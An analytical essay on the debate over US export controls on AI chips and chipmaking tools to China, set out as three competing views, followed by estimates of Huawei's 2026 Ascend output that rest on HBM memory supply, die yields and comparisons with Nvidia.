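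Some of the best support for the third step comes from Chinese scientists. That same month, FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington research institute, quoted three of them in testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. All three had just spoken at a summit at Tsinghua University. Lin Junyang of Alibaba said a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of leading the world in AI within five years, because computing power was short. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI thought the gap might be widening. Yao Shunyu of Tencent called production capacity the main bottleneck.

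McGuire considered what would happen if China imported three million H200s in 2026. At a TPP of 15,832 each, they would add about 47 billion TPP. His middle forecast for Huawei that year was half a million 910Cs at 12,000 TPP each and half a million 950s at 8,000 each, for a total of roughly 10 billion. The imports would therefore give China nearly five times as much computing power as Huawei's output that year.

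Nothing like that has happened. The cap in the January 2026 rule would allow three million only after Nvidia had shipped six million H200s to American users. H200s for customers based in China brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended on 26 July, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), and Chinese restrictions prevented Nvidia from selling all the chips that Washington had licensed. Beijing held back even when Washington offered the much faster H200, which casts doubt on McGuire's view that China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a ploy to get better chips. Beijing may be waiting for Blackwells, or it may care more about protecting Chinese chipmakers than he assumed.

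In Congress, both parties lean towards denying China advanced chips. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, said she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the United States (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The next day two House chairmen, John Moolenaar and Brian Mast, called on Congress to pass export control legislation before the end of the year (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*).

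The two parties may agree less than this suggests. Warren attacks Nvidia's legal sales as well as the illegal ones. Scott complained about smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and rented computing, and a senator could want to stop all three and still accept licensed sales of H200s.

### Chips or the machines that make them

Supporters of denial also differ over which restriction matters most. The hearings in December 2026 were mainly about chips, but McGuire puts more weight on the machines that make them. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* in 2025, he accepted that China was very good at replacing foreign products with its own and had done so in many industries. But he called chipmaking "the single hardest thing on earth for them to indigenize", because China cannot buy the tools for making advanced chips.

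Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington research institute, treated the two as parts of one system. In *Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022), he described four choke points in the first AI chip controls: the chips, the software for designing them, the machines for making them, and the components for building those machines. Each one blocks a way around the one before it. If China cannot buy chips, it will try to make them, and if it cannot buy the machines for making them, it will try to build those too.

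The case for restricting machines first is that a lithography machine can print chips for well over a decade, while a chip adds a fixed amount of computing power and is out of date within a few years. But chips can be put to use sooner, which is the case for restricting them first. A server full of H200s can start work within weeks, while a new machine needs many months of installation and tuning before it produces working chips. Someone should therefore worry most about chips if they expect the decisive AI systems to arrive in two or three years, and about machines if they expect a 20-year contest.

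The chip controls also depend on the machine controls more than the reverse. A ban on chip sales would achieve little if SMIC could buy all the machines it wanted, because the orders would move to Chinese factories. But Washington can restrict machines while allowing chip sales, and a supporter of sales can consistently favour very strict controls on machines, since these also limit what Huawei can make. The January 2026 rule fits that combination, as it eased sales of the H200 and left the restrictions on machines unchanged.

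### The case for selling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of selling AI chips to China, and Trump administration officials have used much the same argument. Programmers who have built up years of code in CUDA have a strong reason to keep buying Nvidia's chips, and every tool they write makes those chips more useful to other programmers. Huang and the officials argue that the rest of the world is more likely to stay on American technology if China's developers do, and that other countries may eventually follow if those developers move to Huawei's.

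When the administration let the H20 back into China in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on CNBC that the United States would sell China only its fourth-best chip, but enough of them to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that selling an older chip would stop Huawei from taking the whole Chinese market and using that to grow and compete abroad.

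Another part of the argument is that revenue from China would pay for American research and jobs. In May 2025 Huang valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion. McGuire says China provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls.

Huang repeated the Huawei argument on 1 December 2026, in prepared remarks for a closed interview with two House committees. He said restrictions on American suppliers could give Huawei a protected home market in which to build its scale, technology and standards. According to EconoTimes, he warned against repeating "the same mistake we made with 5G". Huawei became the world's largest maker of equipment for 5G mobile networks, helped by huge orders at home, and the United States had no large manufacturer to offer as an alternative.

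Opponents reject the 5G comparison for two reasons. At Davos, Amodei argued that spreading American technology may have made sense for telecoms equipment but that AI has far greater strategic consequences, according to Digital Watch's *Amodei warns US AI chip exports to China risk national security*. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed McGuire for ChinaTalk, said that Huawei overtook weak Western competitors in telecoms, but that in AI chips it faces Nvidia and TSMC, two of the strongest companies in the world, without access to the factories or many of the machines they use.

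The sales argument also assumes that Nvidia would take orders from Huawei. If Huawei already sells every AI chip it can make, an Nvidia sale in China takes nothing from it and gives the Chinese buyer more computing power. Sales would hurt Huawei only if it had unsold chips, or if the prospect of losing orders made it and SMIC invest less in new capacity. McGuire believes Chinese production falls well short of demand. If he is right, most of the damage to Huawei that the argument predicts would not occur.

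The claim about research funding is weak for now. In May 2026 Nvidia had just announced record quarterly earnings, and its forecast included no revenue from China, according to FOX Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. As long as buyers in other countries want more chips than Nvidia can supply, losing a Chinese order costs it little. That would change if demand elsewhere fell.

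McGuire adds that Chinese cloud companies build few large data centres abroad because they lack chips, so selling them chips could create new competitors for American cloud companies. He also objects to any policy of selling chips slightly better than China's best, because it rewards American companies for exaggerating how good Huawei's chips are.

### What Huang told Congress

Huang's public statements have been hard to reconcile. In November 2025 he said China was "going to win the AI race", and then that it was "nanoseconds behind", as Tom's Hardware reported. In May 2026 he told FOX Business that China had "all the chips they need" and that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence". If China has all the chips it needs, the controls aren't depriving it of any it needs, but it also has little reason to buy Nvidia's, and the $50 billion market is mostly gone.

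Huang (2026) was much more cautious in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written evidence to the Senate on 3 December 2026. He did not mention Huawei or ask for sales to China, although he had raised Huawei with the House two days before. He said that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, that America should get the best chips first and in the largest numbers, and that open models were important. The first point repeats the argument for sales to China without mentioning China. He added that the government sets policy and Nvidia must comply, and that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" his company's place in geopolitics.

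Huang's position changed most on smuggling. He had once been certain that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China and that China was not using American chips to train its weapons, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, quotes his new answer to Scott: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled". Huang still maintains that Nvidia complied with the law and did not knowingly sell restricted chips to anyone who would divert them.

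Huang was under pressure when he testified, because lawmakers were investigating Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed and his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence, but he says he does not believe she is a Chinese asset. In June he had declined Warren's invitation to testify and offered a tour of Nvidia's headquarters instead (Stan, 2026, *Huang declines Senate testimony on Nvidia China chip sales*). His caution in December may therefore reflect his legal position more than his opinion of the controls. Lutnick is due before the same committee on 17 December (PBS News, 2026, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*) and will probably have to defend the sales policy himself.

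### The case that the controls backfire

For years Beijing urged Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, but most bought Nvidia's because they were better. Supporters of the backfire view say that the controls succeeded where this urging had failed, because a company that might lose its American supply has a practical reason to accept a worse chip and help the supplier fix it. Huawei gets guaranteed orders, money for research and thousands of engineers who report faults. As its chips improve, Chinese companies can do without foreign ones more easily, and the threat to withhold them loses force. In their view, the United States will have delayed China by a few years but created a permanent competitor.

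Peter Wennink, then chief executive of ASML, said in January 2023 that if China could not get his company's machines, it would eventually develop its own. Two months later Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, predicted that China's chip industry would be reborn under the sanctions. Both had commercial reasons to say so, since ASML wanted to keep selling to China and Huawei wanted customers to believe in its future.

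Chinese analysts made a similar case in November 2026, after shipments of the H200 had stopped. Tao (2026) quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*. Ma thinks a long halt could speed up the move to Chinese chips. Companies that had planned to run their models on H200s now have to change those plans. Chen Jing, of a Chinese technology research institute, says chips from Huawei and Cambricon can already handle many inference tasks.

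Huang uses much of this argument too, but he thinks sales can still solve the problem. A firm believer in the backfire view would doubt that, because a Chinese manager who lived through Washington's reversals over the H20 has good reason to develop a domestic supplier even while American chips are available. Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China was turning down the H200 because it wanted independence in semiconductors.

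One objection is that China's campaign began long before the AI chip controls. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and published its *Made in China 2025* industrial plan in 2015, so some of the progress since 2022 would have happened anyway. Another is that orders and money do not replace the chipmaking machines China lacks. Whether the controls lose force as Chinese chips improve also depends on their aim. Every improvement weakens them if they are meant to keep China from reaching a fixed level of capability, but if they are meant to keep it behind the United States, they weaken only when China improves faster than Nvidia and TSMC do.

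### Beijing's stated objections

The Chinese government officially objects that the controls are illegitimate, a separate claim from the prediction that they will fail. Its ministries say that the United States stretches national security to cover ordinary trade, imposes its laws on other countries' companies, and wants to hold back China's development. In December 2022, China filed a complaint against the chip controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to settle questions of national security.

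The Commerce Ministry used similar terms on 17 November 2026 about the limit on rented computing. Tao reports that it "firmly opposed" the measure, saying it interfered in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies and disrupted global semiconductor supply chains. The objection to American jurisdiction over foreign companies has some merit, because a Malaysian data centre that rents chips to a Chinese customer may not be breaking any Malaysian law. But Beijing claimed the same worldwide reach in its own rare-earth rules of October 2025, which weakens its objection in principle.

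### Where the three views agree

The three sides agree more than their rhetoric suggests. McGuire, Yao Shunyu and the analysts in the *Global Times* all regard China's production of advanced chips, or of the machines that make them, as a bottleneck. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms expert whom Tao quotes, expects the gap between the best American and Chinese models to last "for quite some time", though he thinks China could match or beat the United States at making AI cheap and widely available.

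Those who want to deny China advanced chips and those who want to sell them to China agree that American customers should get the best chips first, and both condemn smuggling. The House Select Committee on the CCP says that Huang accepted the need for strong licensing rules, although the committee is one of his fiercest critics and chose the excerpts itself. The administration is becoming more cautious about sales. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, said on 29 November that Washington would tighten the controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, and that sales of the next generation would face stricter procedures.

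### The factual questions that divide them

Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts:

1. **How many AI chips can China make?** Low output favours denial, and it also undermines the claim that Nvidia's sales take customers from Huawei. If Huawei could supply most of the Chinese market, denial would achieve less. Sales would then make sense if Chinese buyers still preferred Nvidia, and the backfire view would look right if they did not.
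2. **Can China build the machines?** If it will need foreign lithography machines for another decade, denial can work for that long. If Chinese machines are only a few years away, the controls have an expiry date, as the backfire view predicts.
3. **How tightly does foreign software bind Chinese developers?** The sales view needs CUDA to be hard to leave, because otherwise selling chips buys no loyalty. If developers can move but rarely return, each year of denial helps Huawei permanently.
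4. **How much foreign computing power still gets through?** A small leak favours denial. A large one is harder to interpret. Supporters of denial would call for better enforcement, and supporters of sales would say that Washington might as well sell openly and keep track of the buyers.
5. **How much does the shortage hold back Chinese AI?** Denial looks worthwhile if Chinese models are falling years behind, or if Chinese companies cannot serve their customers. It looks expensive if the gap is a few months and Chinese engineers keep finding ways to use less computing power.
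6. **What do the controls mean for China's armed forces?** If military AI needs very large numbers of advanced chips, denial can limit it. Huang told FOX Business that China already has "more than ample" technology for its national security needs. If so, the controls do little to restrain its army, and selling H200s adds less to the danger.
7. **Do the controls speed up China's own industry?** The backfire view requires that Chinese companies invested, bought and learned more because of the controls than they otherwise would have. The sales view also requires that renewed American sales would slow them down again.

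## How many AI chips China can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips will supply the theoretical computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia's will supply. Published estimates of Huawei's output differ by a factor of two or more, but the gap with Nvidia is much larger than that.

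### How Epoch AI gets to 1.5 million

Epoch AI bases its estimate on memory supply, assuming that Huawei will run out of memory before any other input. The three Ascend chips in production use different kinds of memory, so Epoch estimates the supply of each kind separately.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
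| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled | 430,000 | 0.76 | 327,000 |
| All | | 1,500,000 | | 867,000 |

The total is slightly below Epoch AI's 880,000, probably because Epoch AI assumes a somewhat faster 910C.

The 750,000 for the 950PR comes from a Tom's Hardware report of Huawei's plans. The 910C figure takes more work. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the last months of 2024, before the American ban on it took effect. Epoch AI then reasons roughly as follows:

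1. At 16 gigabytes a stack, the stockpile came to 208 million gigabytes.
2. Huawei got 80% of it, or 166 million.
3. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, Huawei made 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128. Those chips contain 97 million gigabytes. Packaging ruins a fifth of the parts, so making them used up 122 million.
4. The remaining 45 million gigabytes, after the same losses, are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

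Huawei also received smuggled HBM in 2025. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei used it in that year's 910Cs, which left enough HBM in the stockpile to make another 150,000 chips in 2026, for a total of 430,000.

Huawei can't use the stockpiled HBM in the 950DT because the old stacks are too small and too slow. The chip holds four stacks, and even its smaller, 96-gigabyte version needs 24 gigabytes in each. So the 950DT depends on new HBM, either from CXMT and XMC or from smugglers.

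For CXMT, Epoch AI uses a forecast from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, which expects CXMT to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2026, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. (A wafer is the silicon disc on which a factory prints dies.) Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches that rate only in December, and that it takes five months to turn a wafer into finished chips. Together, these cautious assumptions cut the estimated number of chips by three quarters. In the model, Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's output, which is a tenth as large.

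Epoch AI labels its estimate of smuggled HBM highly speculative. It assumed that all the unusual revenue growth at two distributors of Samsung memory came from smuggled HBM, then divided that growth by a price of $15 a gigabyte.

### Other counts, and the dies from TSMC

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 falls between two forecasts that McGuire published in December 2025. His middle forecast was a million chips, or about 630,000 H100-equivalents, and his high forecast was double that. He put Huawei's output at under 3% of Nvidia's in the middle forecast and 4–5% in the high one.

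They reached these similar percentages by different methods. McGuire took the top of the published range for 2025, 400,000 chips, and assumed growth from there. The US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies but finish only 200,000–300,000 chips because of a shortage of HBM. Epoch AI now puts Huawei's 2025 output at 800,000, the figure McGuire used as a deliberately extreme case. If Epoch AI is right, most analysts badly underestimated how many chips the stockpile would allow.

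For later years, Epoch AI is more pessimistic than McGuire about how many chips Huawei can make without foreign memory. McGuire's middle forecast for 2027 is two million Ascend 950s, equivalent to about a million H100s. Epoch AI doesn't expect Huawei to reach that level with Chinese HBM alone until 2028.

The 2025 numbers are also a poor measure of what Chinese factories can make, because so many of the logic dies came from Taiwan. McGuire reports that TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the export controls. The 910B uses one die and the 910C uses two, so the 300,000 910Bs and 1,040,000 910Cs in Epoch AI's count, which includes 2026, need about 2.4 million working dies, or just under three million if a fifth are lost in packaging. TSMC's dies would cover almost all of these. Some had already gone into earlier 910Bs, so SMIC presumably made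 up the difference, but McGuire suspects that SMIC made few of these dies or none. Production of the Ascend 950 is the first real test of how many large AI dies China can make itself.

One older report suggests that dies could run short too. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line, according to a summary by IEEE ComSoc, a society of communications engineers. Those totals included dies already in stock. The 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate would need three million dies, two for each chip. A supply of 1.6 million dies would be enough for only 800,000 chips, however much memory Huawei found. Huawei may have raised its plans since then, and the Wall Street Journal has reported that it expects to ship 1.5 million units in 2026.

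### Why memory is the tightest limit

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence to send China any high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of the stack's area. Every type of HBM then in production exceeded this limit. The requirement also covers HBM that Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea, through the foreign direct product rule.

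The ban covers HBM sold on its own. If the memory is already inside an AI chip, officials look at the chip's performance instead, which is why Nvidia could sell the H20 in China with HBM in it. Smugglers can exploit this distinction. *HBM smuggling* (Stan 2026) cites a report by The Information that HBM enters China through Hong Kong and by way of decoy processors. Huawei, which wants to be China's alternative to Nvidia, has told some customers to find the memory for their AI chips themselves.

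Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, so from 2027 Huawei will depend on whatever HBM it can smuggle and on Chinese HBM, which is not ready. The Chinese memory maker CXMT was the world's fourth-largest supplier of DRAM, the ordinary memory that HBM makers stack, in the second quarter of 2026, with 10% of global revenue. But Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports that only 20–30% of its HBM3E works, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. HBM3E is the generation used in the H200, but in tests CXMT's version performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. Samsung is already selling the next generation, HBM4.

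Stacking makes it hard to raise the yield because every layer has to work. If a stack has eight layers, each with the same independent chance of being good, CXMT's 25% yield for the whole stack implies that each layer succeeds about 84% of the time (0.84⁸ ≈ 0.25). SK Hynix's 70% would require about 96% per layer. At 84% per layer, a twelve-layer stack would work only about 12% of the time. This is one reason to expect most 950DTs in 2026 to be the 96-gigabyte version, which needs eight-layer stacks, rather than the 144-gigabyte version, which needs twelve-layer stacks.

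Every wafer CXMT uses for HBM also reduces its output of ordinary DRAM, which it makes well and can sell at very high prices during the present shortage. A purely commercial company might wait to make HBM, but CXMT is going ahead because Chinese chip designers badly need it and Beijing wants them to have it.

The latest reports make Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM look too high. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reports that CXMT had pushed its HBM3 project back to the second half of 2026. Reuters' *Chinas CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips the Information reports* says that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities in August and planned to expand in 2027. In late October, CXMT still expected "limited production" within two months. Downing (2026) wrote on 25 November, in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, that no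 Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet. With a five-month lag, memory from a wafer that CXMT started in November would be in a finished Ascend in April 2027.

Losing all 240,000 would reduce Huawei's output by about 120,000 H100-equivalents, from 3.8% of Nvidia's output to 3.3%. The loss would matter much more for 2027, when the stockpile is gone.

### Huawei's substitutes for HBM

Half of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 are 950PRs, which contain no HBM. Part of the evidence for this is a purported photograph of the chip, in which the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Huawei could get around the HBM limit and increase its output of H100-equivalents by making more chips like this. But the chips would be slow at decode, the stage in which a model generates its answer. Huawei's published plans up to 2029 include no further chips of this kind.

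Huawei also sells HBM under its own brand, and Downing notes that it has not named its source. CXMT or a smaller Chinese firm could be making more HBM than outsiders realise, or some of the dies could be foreign; a teardown would show which.

Huawei will present its own HBM design at ISSCC, a leading chip conference, in February 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). A custom design could be a better fit than the industry standard for the dies that Chinese factories can make. But a manufacturer still has to make and stack those dies, and CXMT's yields suggest that this is harder than designing the memory.

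### What the shortage has done to prices

In September 2026 Huawei raised its indicated price for a 950DT card to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255), 20–50% more than it had quoted two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Cambricon raised the price of its next chip, provisionally called the 690, by 20–30%, and the smaller companies MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX made similar increases.

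Epoch AI had assumed $20,000 for a 950DT. Even before the increase the price must have been about $25,000–31,000. The new price changes the comparison with Nvidia's B300, for which Epoch AI assumes $40,000:

- Arithmetic per dollar: the B300 gives 6.3 times as much, up from 3.4 times at Epoch AI's price
- Memory bandwidth per dollar: the B300 gives 1.9 times as much, where the two had been level

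This comparison is a little unfair to Huawei, because its price includes other components on the card. Even so, Ascends are weak and no longer good value at these prices. Chinese companies buy them because they cannot legally buy a B300.

Higher memory prices explain part of the increase, but Huawei could pass them on only because its customers had few alternatives. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said at the company's annual conference that month that capacity was too tight to meet even Chinese demand, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026). So Huawei was probably selling every AI chip it could make, as McGuire believed, and sales of American chips would have taken little business from it.

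### Where the gap with Nvidia comes from

Epoch AI also compares Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. It splits the gap into differences in how much working HBM each company gets and how much computing power each pairs with a gigabyte of it.

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
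| Total gap in computing power | 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200× | 11 × 9 ≈ 100× |

Huawei's main problem in 2026 is a shortage of memory. If CXMT carries out its expansion to 100,000 HBM wafers a month, memory will still be short by 2028, but the weakness of Huawei's chips will hold it back nearly as much. By then Nvidia will be selling mostly Rubin Ultra, which Epoch AI expects to have about 19 times the 4-bit speed of an Ascend 950 but less than twice the memory of the 950's larger version.

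The next Ascend, the 960DT, will provide less arithmetic per gigabyte of memory than the 96-gigabyte 950DT. Huawei plans to release it in the first quarter of 2027 with 288 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes a second, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Going by Huawei's roadmap, it will have twice the arithmetic speed of the 950DT but three times the memory, so a given supply of HBM will make a third as many chips and provide two thirds as much arithmetic. But each chip can hold larger models and write answers much faster. Huawei moved the release forward from late 2027, which is a strange choice for a company short of memory unless it expects that it or its customers will find more.

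The gap of 200 times is for the chips China needs most. It leaves out the 750,000 950PRs because they contain no HBM, although their memory may well be Chinese. With them included, chips with Chinese memory would supply about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, and Nvidia would be ahead by a factor of 46. Counting the stockpile and smuggled memory as well, to reflect what Huawei actually sells, lowers the factor to 26.

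Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on computing power. If Huawei uses only Chinese-made HBM, Epoch AI expects it to ship 1.4% as much memory bandwidth as Nvidia in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, compared with about 0.5% and 1% as much computing power. China is therefore a little less weak in serving models to users, which depends more on bandwidth, than in training them.

### What Huawei gains from smaller dies

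Huawei accepted lower performance in the Ascend 950 so that it could make more chips. How well this could work can be estimated with the yield formula, Y = e^(−D×A), where Y is the share of chips without defects, D is the number of defects per unit area, and A is the chip's area. Epoch AI's example of a phone chip has a 70% yield and an area of 137 square millimetres, so D = −ln(0.70) ÷ 137 ≈ 0.0026 defects per square millimetre.

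A standard wafer is 300 mm across. After allowing for the waste at its edge, it has room for about 80 dies of 665 mm² or 143 dies of 400 mm². That gives:

| | 910C (two 665 mm² dies) | 950 (two 400 mm² dies) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dies that work | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Chips per wafer | 7 | 25 |
| H100-equivalents per wafer | 5.4 | 12.8 |

Each 950 has only two thirds of a 910C's arithmetic speed, but a wafer of 950s provides more than twice as much in total as a wafer of 910Cs. McGuire thinks the drop in performance per chip may be a sign that SMIC is struggling to make large dies. He may be right, but the slower chip was also a sensible response by Huawei.

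The defect rate is illustrative, not measured at SMIC's factories. If it is roughly right and a fifth of the dies are lost in packaging, 1.07 million Ascend 950s would take about 54,000 wafers, or 4,500 a month. At the same defect rate, the same number of 910Cs would take about 16,000 wafers a month. This makes Epoch AI's figure of three million dies more plausible than Bloomberg's older figure of 1.6 million would suggest, because the stock of TSMC dies can go into the 910C and SMIC only has to make the small dies for the 950.

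Smaller dies do not ease the memory shortage. They also leave Huawei with a problem later, because it wants its chips to be four times as fast by late 2028 and SMIC's next process will fit only about 20% more transistors in a given area. Most of the improvement has to come from larger dies, which lower the yield again, or from more dies in each package, which adds joints that can fail and increases the amount of good silicon lost when one does. Stacking logic dies would help, but Huawei does not plan to do it in an Ascend before 2030.

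### Linking thousands of weaker chips

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which contains 384 of its 910C chips, has the computing power of about 290 Nvidia H100s. A rack of 72 Nvidia B200s has the computing power of about 160. Huawei's system therefore uses more than five times as many chips to get about 1.8 times the computing power.

A large job can stay on the CloudMatrix's fast network. An Nvidia chip transfers data at 900 gigabytes a second within its rack but only 100 beyond it, while a CloudMatrix chip maintains 400 across all 16 racks. This suits mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many smaller networks called experts and send each token to just a few of them. Huawei can spread the experts over hundreds of chips, so each chip holds less in memory. Huawei says 96% of the messages between experts are two bytes long, so how quickly a chip can send a message matters more than how much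 data its link can carry.

The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the last quarter of 2026, extends the idea to 8,192 chips. No affordable network lets that many chips all exchange data at full speed. Huawei groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the system. Neighbouring chips have fast direct links, but data for a distant chip must pass through several switches that other chips are also using. Huawei advertises about one terabyte a second in each direction for each chip. That is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network. The data may arrive much more slowly, but Huawei has not published the measurements that would show the difference.

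So the software has to keep most of the traffic local, which isn't possible for some jobs. Large systems also break more often. If any given chip or its links had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each day, a 72-chip rack would have a failure on 0.7% of days and an 8,192-chip system on 56%. Engineers can work around failures with spare chips and frequent backups, but this uses up some of the computing power that the extra chips were meant to add.

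In September 2026, Huawei cut the planned size of its next system, built from Ascend 960s, from 15,488 chips to 4,096. Experts quoted by 三立新聞網 attribute the cut to shortages of manufacturing capacity and HBM. The new system will have half as many chips as the Atlas 950, but each will be twice as fast, so its total arithmetic speed will be about the same. Huawei may instead have decided that this was big enough, or that 15,000 chips would be too hard to keep running.

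Linking chips gets more out of the ones Huawei has, but it doesn't make up for the shortage of chips, so Huawei can't build many Atlas 950s. If every 950DT in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 went into an Atlas 950, there would be 39 of them. McGuire calculated that even in his high forecast Huawei could make only about 600 by the end of 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 racks.

### Cambricon and the other Chinese chipmakers

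Besides Huawei, the Chinese companies that design AI chips include Cambricon, Baidu, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Biren, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX. Epoch AI assumes in its model that Huawei accounts for 80% of the computing power that Chinese designers produce. If so, the others would together add about 220,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, bringing the Chinese total to 1.1 million, or just under 5% of Nvidia's. China's total would be an even smaller percentage of the American total, which also includes AI chips from Google, AMD and other designers.

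In the short run, companies other than Huawei add little to the national total because they need the same memory. Cambricon and T-Head have been testing CXMT's HBM3E and hope to use it in products in 2027, which would leave less for Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028. Competition could still help China if Cambricon's designs get more performance from each gigabyte than Huawei's do, or if one company's failed chip doesn't delay the others.

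### What China might make by 2030

Analysts expect CXMT to triple its DRAM capacity by 2030 and to raise the share used for HBM from about 9% in 2026 to more than 30%. Epoch AI also considered a more optimistic case, in which Chinese memory makers together start two million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. In this case, Huawei would make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030.

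This is only 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, which is reassuring for someone who wants the United States to keep a large lead. But it would also be 14–20 times what Huawei makes now, and more than half of what Nvidia makes in 2026. If the aim is to keep China below some fixed level of computing power, the controls would have delayed China by about four or five years.

Epoch AI's calculation is rough. It assumes that Huawei makes only one AI chip model in 2030, the Ascend 980, whose specifications nobody has published, and that SMIC can supply enough logic dies to use all that memory.

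Smuggling would not close the gap either. In an Epoch AI scenario for 2028, Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM as it could get from Chinese suppliers, and its output reaches only about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. At $15 a gigabyte, the smuggled HBM would cost more than $40 billion, an implausibly large sum to hide.

### How wrong the estimate for 2026 could be

Several of Epoch AI's inputs rest on a single report or an outright guess. The table changes them one at a time.

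| Change to the assumptions | Huawei's output (H100-equivalents) | Share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 880,000 | 3.8% |
| Huawei got 70% of the HBM stockpile, not 80% | 780,000 | 3.4% |
| Huawei got 90% of the stockpile | 980,000 | 4.3% |
| CXMT and XMC supply no HBM in time | 760,000 | 3.3% |
| CXMT and XMC supply twice as much HBM | 1,000,000 | 4.4% |
| Huawei makes half as many 950PRs | 690,000 | 3.0% |
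| Smuggled HBM makes five times as many 950DTs | 1,040,000 | 4.5% |
| Huawei has only 1.6 million logic dies | 510,000 | 2.2% |

None of these gets Huawei to 5%, and the top of Epoch AI's range is 6%. The last one is the most damaging, and the memory model cannot account for it. Epoch AI acknowledges that its forecasts based on Chinese HBM are upper limits if logic dies or packaging run short before HBM does.

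The smuggling estimate could easily be too high or too low. Reuters reports that HBM can cost several times more through unofficial channels. If the two distributors charged three times the price Epoch AI assumed, they sold a third as much memory for the same revenue. But they might have sold it cheaply to middlemen who took most of the profit, and their accounts would not include sales by other smugglers.

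Counting in H100-equivalents probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips. McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that a 910C delivers 60% of an H100's performance, whereas its specifications imply 76%. Applying the lower figure to all 430,000 of the 910Cs for 2026 would cut the total by about 70,000 H100-equivalents. Counting by bandwidth instead would raise the total.

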